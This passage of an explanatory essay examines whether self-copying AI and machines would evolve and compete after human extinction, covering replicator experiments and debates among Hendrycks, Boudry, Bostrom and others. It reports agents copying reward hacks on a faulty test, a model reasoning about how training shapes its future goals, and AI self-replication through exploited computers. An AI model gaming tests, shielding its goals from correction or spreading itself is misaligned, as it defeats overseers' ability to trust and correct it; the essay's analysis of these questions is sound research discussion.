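The models in these experiments stored little beyond their own genomes. Hintze also tried to make a real language model reproduce by teaching, using Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights and is very small by current standards. A model cannot recite everything it has learned, so the parent generated a large body of text and a new model trained on it.

Training on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) took about two days on a rented data-centre GPU or three on a consumer graphics card. The child learned to reproduce the genome almost perfectly, but on seven standard tests it kept only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing. It was more likely to keep the facts its parent predicted with the most confidence. In one projection, the child levels off at about 41% of the lead no matter how long it trains, but a straight line, which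 has no plateau, fits the results equally well.

Hintze measured only one generation. If every generation kept a third of the previous one's lead, the grandchildren would have a ninth of the original lead and the great-grandchildren about 4%. Training 100 children on five times as much text would take about four and a half years on one graphics card. An industry with its own data centres could do that, but it could also copy the original file exactly with almost no computing.

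The models best able to evolve this way are too small to write a replicator. Hintze tested nine leading AI models, and five wrote a genome that worked for at least two generations. The smallest model of any kind to do this had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

### Would evolution switch itself off?

Hintze concludes that evolution in such replicators may limit itself. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so lineages that copy themselves more exactly leave more working offspring. Living things never reach perfect accuracy, partly because greater accuracy has drawbacks for them, but a language model can, and its lineage then stops evolving.

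Experiments in Avida support the first part of this argument. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) reports that programs adapted best over about 15,000 generations with 4.6 mutations per copy. When the mutation rate could itself evolve, it ended up far lower and the programs adapted much less. Otherwise identical programs that never mutated won all 50 contests against programs with the best long-term rate, each in fewer than 40 generations.

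But exact copiers do not always win. In a simpler world that alternated between two seasons, Clune and colleagues ran 250 contests that each lasted one season. Lineages with the best long-term mutation rate won 238 of them, and lineages that never mutated won two. A lineage that mutates can win if useful mutations are easy enough to reach that it finds one soon enough to make up for its harmful ones. When an improvement requires several changes that are harmful by themselves, the exact copiers usually take over first.

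Most improvements to a complicated machine are probably of the second kind, so Hintze's conclusion seems plausible for random errors in design files. It is less convincing as a prediction that machines would stop changing altogether. The frozen populations could switch off mutation with one small edit because mutation was a step in their own program, but no edit to a design file would stop tools from wearing. A frozen design would also do badly when its surroundings changed, for instance when the scrap it depended on ran out, and any lineage that still varied might then replace it.

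Machines that copy themselves perfectly could still change deliberately. Hintze suggests that a model could copy its weights exactly, then train the copy further on a collection of texts that it inherits and alters. He did not test this method, but it would avoid the loss of knowledge and most of the broken offspring.

### Replicators from random programs

All of these experiments began with a replicator that a person or an AI had designed. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, instead filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 random strings, each 64 bytes long. In every round the computer joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a program that could rewrite itself, and then separated the strings. Although nothing in the simulation rewarded copying, replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

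This happened about as often without random mutation. Replicators took over within the first 128 rounds in only three of 1,000 runs, so they were rarely in the soup from the start. The team concluded that they arose mainly because the programs kept rewriting themselves and one another.

A follow-up from the same Google group weakens that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test in *BFF* that can recognise a replicator before it spreads. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Generating strings completely at random took 29 million, but random strings with a higher share of working instructions took only 94,000. Random generation is therefore at least as good as the soup at finding replicators if the strings contain enough working instructions. Programs need to interact for a replicator to spread, but one can arise without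 interaction.

How easily replicators appear depends on how short they can be. In a language with only one kind of instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes. None arose by chance in billions of runs, even in a variant where 25 bytes were enough. Yet when the team added one by hand, it often took over quickly.

Replicators also arose in the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s. More capable replicators, which used the chip's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory, later replaced the early ones. So real machine code is not always too brittle to evolve, at least when the programs are 16 bytes long and the computer runs whatever bytes are in its memory.

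### From programs to physical machines

These experiments leave little doubt that selection would act on machines whose copies varied. They are much weaker evidence that machines would vary in useful ways, or that replicating machines could appear by accident. In the soup, copying a byte takes one instruction and the simulated computer never breaks. A physical replicator has to mine and refine materials, then make and assemble thousands of parts, so one will not form from scrap by chance.

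Physical generations are also slow. An industry that copied itself every year or two would take 16 to 32 years to go through Hintze's 16 generations. By then the industry might be close to its energy and heat limits, so random errors would have little time to change it while it grew. Evolution could continue afterwards as new machines replaced old ones, but if each machine lasted ten years, the 15,000 generations of the Avida experiments would take 150,000 years.

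Software could evolve much faster on any computers still running. Hintze's block-catching lineage took about 42 seconds per step, so a data centre could run about 2,000 steps on one day of generator fuel. If people died suddenly and left today's machines behind, any such evolution would stop when the power ran out.

A machine's design file might be easier to evolve than an ordinary program. Much of the file would be quantities such as thicknesses, speeds and temperatures, which can change slightly without breaking anything, like the settings in Hintze's deliberately bad replicator. But good error correction would make such accidental changes very rare.

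Deliberate redesign is therefore the most likely source of variation in a self-sufficient industry. Suppose the AI systems at different sites revise their own designs, and each new site copies the design of the site that built it. Sites with designs that can be copied faster will become more common. This is natural selection even if every change is intentional and no file contains an error. It could work within a few generations, because an engineer can change many parts at once and test the new design before building it.

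## What selection would favour with nobody choosing

If AI systems kept revising factories after people were gone, selection would favour anything that helped a site make more copies of itself, such as a better smelter or a tendency to take copper from neighbouring sites. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. He was mainly worried about companies and armies competing to use AI, but also warned that evolution "can go on without us".

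### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems vary, because there will be many of them and users want them for different jobs.
2. New systems resemble old ones, because developers copy, adapt and imitate what already works.
3. Some systems spread more than others, perhaps because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to switch off.
4. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.
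5. Competition is strong enough for selection to override what developers want.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. The first three of his five premises are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and the main dispute is over the other two.

A system is "selfish" here if it acts in ways that spread its own information, such as its code or design, often at the expense of others and whatever its motive. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. Lions don't intend to spread their genes, but a gene that made males spare all cubs would soon become rare. Hendrycks compares an AI system told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has every option the first has, plus illegal ones it can hide, so it does better whenever one of those is useful.

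Selfish systems need not seek power. In an appendix, Hendrycks points out that an agent that hoards resources may do worse than one that uses them to produce offspring, and that elephants evolve to be smaller and less powerful where there are no predators. An agent may even sacrifice itself to save its relatives. So a machine that kept all the power for itself might leave no copies, and a lineage of small, dull machines that put everything into copying would still count as selfish.

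Animals also cooperate, and Hendrycks asks whether their reasons for doing so would protect people. Trading favours works only while each side has something to offer, and people would eventually have little to offer a far more capable AI. Helping relatives can evolve when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is how closely related the two are, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. Between a person and an AI, *r* is practically zero. But two machines built from the same file have an *r* of 1, so selection would favour a machine that gave itself up for spare parts whenever its copies gained more than it lost. After human extinction, the likely result would be close cooperation within lineages and competition between them, much as chimpanzees help members of their own troop and attack other troops.

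### Breeding AI like dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. The table lists the features that matter most for machines.

| Feature | Strongly Darwinian | Weakly Darwinian |
|---|---|---|
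| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Perfect, or too poor to preserve anything |
| Inheritance | From parents only | From anyone |
| Changes | Small | Large redesigns |
| Reason for success | The individual's own traits | Luck |
| Who decides which ones reproduce | Nobody | An intelligent breeder |

AI development today is towards the right of this table, because companies borrow one another's ideas, redesign systems from scratch and decide which ones to release. Boudry and Friederich think the last row matters most, and their example is dogs. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Other breeders produced dogs for fighting, and an army could likewise breed lethal AI. An AI is domesticated if people control its reproduction, but that doesn't make it safe.

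Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks uses a broad meaning of natural selection, which includes breeding, to argue that selection applies to AI, but a narrow one, in which nobody chooses, to argue that selection produces selfishness. The objection seems fair, but Hendrycks had anticipated part of it. If a company that breeds AI for docility loses its customers to one that breeds for profit, competition determines which trait is selected, whatever the breeders would prefer. Boudry and Friederich reply that airliners and nuclear reactors became safer under competition because passengers and regulators insisted on safety. The two sides disagree mainly about what buyers and governments will reward, and there would be no buyers or governments after human extinction.

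Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, raise another objection in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises by itself. They don't find the comparison with farm animals reassuring. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, whereas breeding AI for intelligence could make it better at deceiving people and escaping. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs are now far better than any grandmaster and no harder to control. This comparison is weak because a chess program can only play chess.

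### When the breeder is gone

Both sides agree that machines reproducing on their own under blind selection would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots inside a walled park fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to build their offspring. They accept that many generations of this contest would probably produce machines that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call AI whose reproduction escapes human control "feral", like a domestic animal that has returned to breeding on its own.

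Human extinction would make every surviving replicator feral at once, and some of the traits that people had bred for would become fatal. A factory that needed a person's approval before each copy would make no more copies, and neither would one that shut down after a missed safety inspection. This selection would need no mutation and would take only one generation. If every factory needed approval, the population would die out as its machines wore out. Otherwise, the surviving lineages would be those whose owners had allowed them to continue or had failed to stop them.

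Other bred traits could last much longer. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from dogs that people bred, and that AI could likewise become feral but never wild. A robot's habit of stepping aside for pedestrians would do it no harm when there were no pedestrians, so selection would not remove it, and accurate copying could preserve it for centuries.

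Tests that people set up to select designs might also keep running after those people are gone. If an automated factory copied only designs that passed a safety test, selection would favour designs that pass, whether or not they are safe, and nobody would be there to fix a test that had stopped measuring safety. A bad test could even end the whole population, as Hintze's nearly sterile variant did.

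Survivors of a collapse could go on breeding some machines. Boudry notes that medieval crops and dog breeds came from the separate choices of thousands of farmers and owners, without central planning. Villagers who supplied a part that a machine couldn't make would decide whether it reproduced, and would presumably favour machines that were useful to them. They would have no such control over a self-sufficient industry, so survivors could domesticate only the machines that still depended on them.

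### What Boudry has changed

Boudry restated the case in May 2026 in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, another version of the essay about brooms. Boudry keeps the distinction between breeding and blind selection but takes a different view of feral AI. In their paper, Boudry and Friederich said only that an accidental or deliberate release was hard to rule out. Boudry now finds it plausible that one is "bound to happen at some point". The two also called feral, superintelligent AI a grave danger to human societies, while Boudry concludes in the essay that feral systems would not be the end of the world.

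Boudry's reassurance about feral AI depends on defenders. Computer viruses have been evolving against antivirus software for decades without a catastrophe, and he expects tame AI to hunt down feral AI in the same way. After human extinction, nobody would update the antivirus software, and tame AI could help only if it kept running and still had a reason to hunt. Boudry also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey. He mentions one exception, the large animals that early humans drove to extinction, but replies that feral AI would face tame AI instead of slow-witted animals. In a world without people or tame AI, feral AI might resemble those early humans more than it resembles most parasites and predators.

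In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) pointed out in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They added that this ability makes uncontrolled evolution possible, even though evolution did not produce it.

It is unclear how long blind selection would need to produce a desire for self-preservation, and Boudry's own estimates differ. The essay about brooms says the desire would take thousands of generations to evolve unless somebody programmed it, while *What Does AI Want?* says it would take millions of rounds of selection.

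| | 1,000 generations | 1 million generations |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that last ten years each | 10,000 years | 10 million years |
| Programs that take 42 seconds each, as in one of Hintze's experiments | 12 hours | 16 months |

If Boudry is right, such a drive could evolve from scratch much sooner in software than in factories, as long as the computers kept running. But selfishness in Hendrycks's sense doesn't require a drive. If some factories already spend less time on checks than others, selection can begin with the next copy.

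### A takeover in 400 years

Imagine two industries on an Earth without people. Both could grow by 33% a year if they put their whole surplus into growth. One of them does. The other spends one-eleventh of its surplus on something else, such as maintaining museums for its vanished owners, and grows by 30%. The faster industry starts with 1% of all the machines. After *t* years, the ratio of its machines to the other's is

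(1 ÷ 99) × (1.33 ÷ 1.30)^*t*

Its share rises slowly at first, passes half after about 201 years and reaches 99% after about 403.

| Years | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the faster industry | 1% | 9% | 49% | 90% | 99% |

The curators grow throughout, and end up as 1% of the total only because the others grow a little faster. In this example, anything a lineage values besides its own growth is a handicap. Hendrycks makes a similar point about an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips, which would do badly against rivals without that obsession.

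The time depends on the gap between the growth rates. If the slower industry grew by 30% and the faster by 30.3%, the takeover would take about 4,000 years. The time also depends on the starting share. A lineage that began as one machine in a million would take about 800 years to reach 99%, if it survived the early years, when a single accident could end it.

The example's least realistic assumption is that growth continues for 400 years. In that time the slower industry would multiply by more than 10⁴⁵. If the two industries together began with today's human energy use, within about 35 years they would need as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and the faster one would still have just over 2% of the machines. So on Earth, nearly all of the takeover would have to happen after growth had stopped.

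Competition works differently in a full world, because machines can only replace others that have failed. Suppose machines last ten years on average and one lineage makes replacements 10% faster than the other. The faster lineage would take nearly 1,000 years to go from 1% of the population to 99%. The lineage that grew fastest while the world was empty may have no advantage once it is full. Machines that last longer or need less energy could beat machines that copy quickly, and the curators might even win if they had learned from looking after museums how to make things last.

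The example also assumes that each lineage keeps its growth rate for ever and never learns from the other. The slower industry would have two centuries before it lost its majority, which is plenty of time to notice its rival gaining and copy its methods. If it closed the museums after 50 years, both industries would grow by 33% from then on. The practice would have spread to every machine, although the industry that started it would stay at about 3% of the total.

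### Behaviour that spreads sideways

Most animals inherit only from their parents, but bacteria sometimes pass genes to their neighbours. AI agents (AI systems that use tools and act with little supervision) can learn from any agent whose work they see. Vaid (2026) tested how cheating spreads this way in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*).

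Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct answer could pass. The instructions told agents to report a task that they couldn't complete and forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, which counted as cheating. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

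Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. The neighbour figures are only a correlation, but the team experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw, show that exposure to a cheat can cause cheating. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and not every model is affected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

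The cheating agents had no offspring, and the model's weights never changed. The behaviour spread from one agent to another without any lineage growing, which weakens the analogy with inheritance. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection explains less when more traits pass between lineages. If every factory soon copies its neighbours' best methods, no lineage keeps an advantage for the centuries it would need to take over.

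Hendrycks would still count imitation as a kind of inheritance, since the argument requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones. On this view, selection acts on the behaviour rather than the machines, so a habit could spread even if it harmed the machines that copied it, as Hendrycks says of ideologies that drive people to their deaths. With no people left, a shortcut that produced defective parts but passed the quality checks could reach every factory much faster by imitation than by descent.

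That requires the habit to last, and in Vaid's experiments it mostly didn't. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Selection can hardly favour a habit that fades with each new task. The habit might last longer if agents stored it in a shared memory or trained their successors on it, but Vaid tested neither.

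### Would intelligence last?

In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), a starship crew finds clouds of tiny metal machines on a planet, each no cleverer than an insect. One scientist guesses that they descend from robots that arrived on an alien ship millions of years earlier. The aliens died, and the robots kept copying themselves and fighting one another. The big, clever ones needed too much energy and lost to small ones that could run on sunlight. When threatened, the small machines gather into swarms and wipe the memories of people and machines with magnetic fields.

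Lem chose the ending, so the novel isn't evidence that simple machines would win. It is useful as a thought experiment because it separates long survival from intelligence, which people tend to assume go together.

Intelligence uses resources that could otherwise go to copying. If computing takes a fifth of an industry's output, it has to make the other four-fifths at least 25% more productive to make up for the loss (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). When selection favours only copying, it can remove whatever doesn't contribute to it. In a 1967 experiment by Sol Spiegelman's group, RNA molecules selected only for how well they were copied lost 83% of their length. One of Hintze's language models likewise lost a component it did not need for copying. Long designs also need more accurate copying than short ones, though error correction largely removes that disadvantage for machines.

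Selection can favour complexity when it gives access to something that simpler rivals cannot use. In Avida, the reward for doing calculations can outweigh the disadvantage of longer code, and the Z80 replicators that used the chip's built-in copying instructions displaced simpler ones. An industry that has to find new ores as old ones run out, or invent substitutes for metals it can no longer get, faces problems that a fixed routine cannot solve. It would probably need intelligence for as long as its surroundings kept changing. It might need much less once it ran on sunlight and recycled nearly everything.

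Simple things can also exploit cleverer ones. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research give the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals despite having no intelligence. Tierra's parasites used their hosts' copying instructions. The machine equivalent might be a program that inserts its own design into another lineage's production orders. But such parasites cannot replace their hosts, because they need them to reproduce.

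Boudry points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is less reassuring for an industry with a single chip plant than for a species with millions of separate members, because a parasite that ruined the only plant would doom both the industry and itself.

Lem's tiny machines copy themselves and need nothing from the clever machines they destroy, so they are not parasites and the evidence from Tierra doesn't count against them. But nobody knows how to fit everything that copying requires into a body the size of a fly, or into a swarm of them. A lineage of bulldozers and chip plants could not reach that size by gradually shedding parts, because copying requires most of the parts it might lose.

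Bacteria are the closest real equivalent to tiny self-replicating machines. They are simple, copy themselves in minutes, and have been on Earth for billions of years. They have not eliminated trees or elephants, which are larger and reproduce more slowly but can reach light and food that a single cell cannot. So if tiny replicators did appear, they might well exist alongside large machines instead of replacing them.

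An industry of large machines would still need chips to control its robots, but in a stable world it might lose its intelligence by no longer running the systems that do research, plan ahead or question the industry's purpose. A lineage that switched them off could copy itself slightly faster for thousands of years, then fail when a volcanic eruption dimmed the sunlight or an essential ore ran out. Selection cannot act on events that have not happened yet, but intelligent machines might foresee them and could decide to keep those systems running even though it slowed copying.

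## Whether machines could steer or stop their own evolution

Machines that kept their planning systems running, even though this slowed copying, would be resisting selection in a small way. Boudry and Friederich expect highly advanced AI to go much further. At the end of their paper, they ask why systems far more intelligent than people would submit to blind evolution when they could design their own successors.

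Boudry and Friederich extrapolate from a trend. For billions of years, natural selection was the only process that could produce complex adaptations. Then people began to breed animals, edit genes and design technology. People and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, so human choices already affect the evolution of most mammals by mass. They argue that if human intelligence has reduced the role of natural selection this much, a greater intelligence should reduce it further. They call these considerations "tentative and speculative".

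The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because people mostly control the evolution of other species, as farmers do when they decide which cows reproduce. Nobody makes that decision for humanity. Boudry and Friederich also point to low birth rates in rich countries as a sign that selection is losing influence over people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), treats the same birth rates as a temporary imbalance, because human desires evolved before contraception existed. If technology and society stayed as they are, people who strongly wanted children or disliked contraception would leave more descendants, and those preferences would gradually spread.

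To steer their own evolution, machines would need to predict what a new design would do, including what it would go on to build. Boudry and Friederich accept this. They expect planning only from systems that understand their own situation, and they think software that copied itself like a computer virus could come under blind selection. The machines would also have to agree on what to design for and be able to stop any that broke the agreement. Boudry and Friederich say little about these two requirements.

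Without agreement among lineages, the population could evolve in a direction that none of them wanted, even if every lineage designed its successors intelligently. In the museum example, the industry without museums would take over even if both industries planned every detail of their factories, unless the industry with museums changed its policy. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition produces a world that almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as a historical example.

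### What competition could remove

Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could make minds more efficient but leave the world without value. In the first, uploads, which are human minds running as software, compete by paying specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words, and finally to make decisions about their lives. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves fall behind. The economy could end up as a network of modules, cleverer and richer than anything today, with no conscious being left to benefit.

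In the second scenario the workers remain conscious, but the ones that spread fastest do only repetitive work. Humour, love, art and games disappear because they take time away from that work.

Bostrom thinks a mind made of silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons, so he doesn't object to machines replacing people in itself. He doesn't predict whether competition will favour minds that matter, and argues that there is no strong reason to assume either answer.

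Machines that outlived people might not include any uploads, but the argument applies to any machines that start out conscious or with interests beyond growth. If the machines were never conscious, there would be no consciousness for competition to remove, and animals would be the only conscious beings left after human extinction.

Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive by advertising fitness, as a peacock's tail does. Many such displays evolved to attract mates, which machines that copy themselves don't need. The machines could also prove their quality with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, much as lenders now trust bank statements more than expensive watches. And a display that consumes many resources can be worthless in itself, like the ceremonies in which some chiefs of the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

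### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

A machine society might avoid these futures by preventing the most competitive types from appearing. Error correction could stop nearly all accidental mutations. Designers could also encrypt a replicator's control system so that almost any random change would destroy it. But new types can arise through learning, upgrades and new combinations of old modules. To prevent all of those, a society would have to ban experiments and stop reorganising itself. Even that would fail if some of the founding population already cared only about growth.

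The alternative is to change which types do best, for example by taxing the most competitive and subsidising the others. In the museum example, an authority could take one-eleventh of the surplus of any industry without museums. That industry would then grow at 30% a year instead of 33%, the same rate as the curators, and the two groups' shares would stop changing.

If this authority governed only half of the machines and the other half paid no tax, the untaxed half would rise to 99% of the total in about 200 years, provided growth could continue. The authority would have ended selection within its borders, but not between itself and its rival. Bostrom adds that an authority that foresaw this might abandon its museums long before its rival overtook it.

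Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a single decision-making authority strong enough to prevent any challenge to itself, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement.

A war could also produce a singleton. Advanced machines might be able to commit permanently to an alliance by letting each other inspect their motives. If that alliance won, it would in effect be a singleton, and members that cared about things other than growth could keep the protection they had bargained for before the victory. Bostrom considers war a wasteful and risky way to create a singleton that the machines could set up peacefully.

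A singleton may not be the only way to stop competitive pressure. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination among many parties or a strong advantage for defenders could each do so in principle. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to cover the first two, but a defensive advantage doesn't require one. If defending any site against any attacker took few resources, curators on an Earth with no unclaimed territory could keep their territory and museums for as long as they could replace their machines. They would still fall behind wherever there was unclaimed territory.

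A singleton would also make mistakes more dangerous. Bostrom warns in *What is a Singleton?* that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too, whereas one state among many with a ruinous economic system may lose out to better-run rivals. If one authority ran every factory on Earth and misjudged how long an essential ore would last, all the factories could fail together.

### Dietrich's better machines

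Bostrom worries that evolution will remove what is good in people. In his 2007 essay *After The Humans Are Gone*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich argues that much ordinary human cruelty has an evolutionary origin, so education cannot cure it. He claims, for example, that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed, and compares this with the male langur monkeys that kill infants fathered by their predecessors. People are also causing a mass extinction of other species. Dietrich therefore proposes that people build machines that have the good parts of human nature without the bad, and then choose to die out.

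He considers the objection that machines raised on a purely scientific view of the world would feel no awe, and so would produce no art and no profound science. He answers that they would still face the problems of philosophy, such as why consciousness exists and what makes an action right. He thinks failing to solve these problems would eventually fill them with wonder.

The machine successors in Dietrich's plan are conscious and care about more than growth, so they are the kind of machine Bostrom wants to protect. Dietrich and Bostrom disagree about what would happen to them later. Dietrich allows that some would be defective and that the others would have to deal with them, but he doesn't discuss competition among the machines that aren't defective. Machines built without selfish urges could have descendants with such urges if selection acted on them for long enough, so Dietrich's plan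 would need a singleton or some other way to limit competition.

It also depends on people designing their successors with care and leaving by choice. If a sudden plague wiped people out, the machines left behind would be ones built for jobs such as welding cars and sorting parcels, not ones designed to succeed humans.

### Keeping goals fixed

A singleton could control evolution for long only if its own goals stayed the same. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI would make this possible for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and later members, who can't ask them what they meant, reinterpret what they wrote. Machines could store an entire AI system, including everything that determines its goals, then run it again centuries later and ask it what it meant.

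The stored system would have to survive intact. Error correction would keep its copies accurate, and storing them at many sites would protect them from local disasters. If ten sites each had a 1% chance of losing their copy in any year, and the others replaced any lost copy by the end of the year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. This assumes that losses are independent, which they would not be in a war or if every site had the same faulty equipment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent agents could interrupt such an institution.

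Comparing new versions with an original copy also prevents small changes from adding up. Suppose the machines accept any new version of their controlling AI whose goals differ by no more than 1%, on some measure, from those of a reference version. If the reference is always the previous version, the goals could shift by as much as 100% over 100 versions. Using the original as the reference every time limits the total shift to 1%.

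Comparing a working AI with its stored original is harder than checking a file for errors, because the working AI has to keep learning, and what it learns could change how it behaves even if the original is intact. Shulman has acknowledged that error-correcting codes don't cover every change that could come from learning. He suggests that old programs could be kept available to evaluate later ones. But an AI from the year of the extinction might not understand a factory designed a thousand years later, and might approve one that worked against its goals. Newer versions could explain the design, but the old AI would have to trust their explanation.

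The method would also preserve mistakes. If the original machine prioritized output above everything else, its successors would too, and every check would fail to detect the problem.

### Factions, distance and simple founders

The machines might not begin with a single set of goals. If one AI had deliberately killed everyone, it might already be in control. If a plague struck after several companies or countries had built self-sufficient industries, each industry might continue with its own goals. Exact copying would then make selection between the factions more effective, because it would stop their differences from fading. Each faction would keep its original goals, and the ones whose goals happened to favour growth would gradually take over.

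The factions could avoid this by agreeing on a compromise and building a joint successor to enforce it. Machines might find that easier than governments do, since they could inspect one another's code. They would still have to make sure no faction had a secret factory running a different version.

Distance makes any agreement harder to enforce. Suppose a factory on Earth breaks the rules and starts doubling in size every two years. If the authorities reach it within a month, it will have grown by only about 3%. If the same thing happened at the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, the news would take 4.2 years to reach Earth, and a force travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 42 years to get there. By then the factory could have doubled 23 times, to about 8 million times its original size, if it had enough material.

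A singleton could avoid the delay by sending its enforcers out with the colonists. The enforcers would then have to keep their goals without supervision, so the policing would be only as reliable as the methods for keeping goals fixed. The enforcers could come under strong pressure if, as the economist Robin Hanson argues, competition among colonists favours those that spread fastest.

Founding machines that cannot plan could not steer or stop their own evolution. An engineered microbe or a tiny replicator that fed on road tar would not know that it was evolving. Its makers might have limited its evolution in advance, using error correction or encryption if it was a machine, but then it could not adapt when its food ran out. Survivors of a collapse might still selectively breed some of the machines, but after human extinction, only a more intelligent machine could direct the evolution of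 simple replicators.

### Do today's AI systems try to preserve their goals?

There is a little evidence that present AI systems sometimes think about what their successors will be like. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, read at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Occasionally the model reasoned that developers might train on its answers, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent to become when deciding what to do.

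The researchers had not tried to elicit this behavior, and the test scenarios did not mention training or future models. Their best guess is that it grew out of a habit the model picked up in training, of reasoning at length about how to earn a high score. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, avoid correction, and pursue those goals afterwards. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that its developers wanted it to have the goals it was protecting.

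This is evidence of a rudimentary form of the foresight that machines would need to steer their own evolution without people. The transcripts came from tests, so they do not show that a model can keep its goals through training. The model was also reasoning about a process that people run. Designing a successor from scratch and predicting what that successor would build are much harder problems.

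Højmark and Newman studied individual behaviour, so their report does not address whether separate AI systems could agree on which goals to keep or stop one that refused. The cheating in Vaid's experiments is a discouraging sign, because all the agents were given the same rule and many still copied a teammate that broke it.

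## Competition with wildlife and surviving people

Machines that agreed on their goals and enforced them would still have to share the planet with other life. According to the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, two populations that depend on exactly the same limiting resource cannot coexist for long. If two kinds of animal eat only the same kind of grass, the one that can survive on less grass will eventually graze it down until the other starves.

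### The competition equations

Most populations overlap only partly in what they use. The standard equations for this, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s, count how much of each population's living space the other takes up. For *M* units of machinery and *W* units of wildlife they are

growth of machines = *r*ₘ × *M* × [1 − (*M* + *aW*) ÷ *K*ₘ]

growth of wildlife = *r*ᵥ × *W* × [1 − (*W* + *bM*) ÷ *K*ᵥ]

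Each *r* is a growth rate in an empty world, and each *K* is a carrying capacity. Each unit of wildlife takes up *a* of the machines' places, and each unit of machinery takes up *b* of the wildlife's places. A population grows while fewer than *K* of its places are taken.

Suppose machines and wildlife each have a carrying capacity of 100. Each machine reduces the room for wildlife by 1.5 units, and each unit of wildlife reduces the room for machines by 0.5. The table lists several mixtures of the two.

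| Machines | Wildlife | Machine places taken | Wildlife places taken | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 51 | 101.5 | Machines grow, wildlife shrinks |
| 30 | 70 | 65 | 115 | Machines grow, wildlife shrinks |
| 60 | 30 | 75 | 120 | Machines grow, wildlife shrinks |
| 90 | 5 | 92.5 | 140 | Machines grow, wildlife shrinks |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 150 | Machines stop growing, wildlife cannot return |

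Wildlife disappears even if the machines start with a single unit, and the growth rates affect only how long this takes. Machines that would double every two years on an empty Earth would at first double about every four years, because wildlife already fills half of the places they could occupy.

If each machine also took only 0.5 places from wildlife, both populations would survive, at about 67 units each. This tends to happen when two populations live mostly on different resources. If they shared no resources, each would reach 100 units. If each machine took 1.5 places from wildlife and each unit of wildlife took 1.5 places from machines, whichever population was well established first would win, so a few machines could not get started in a full forest.

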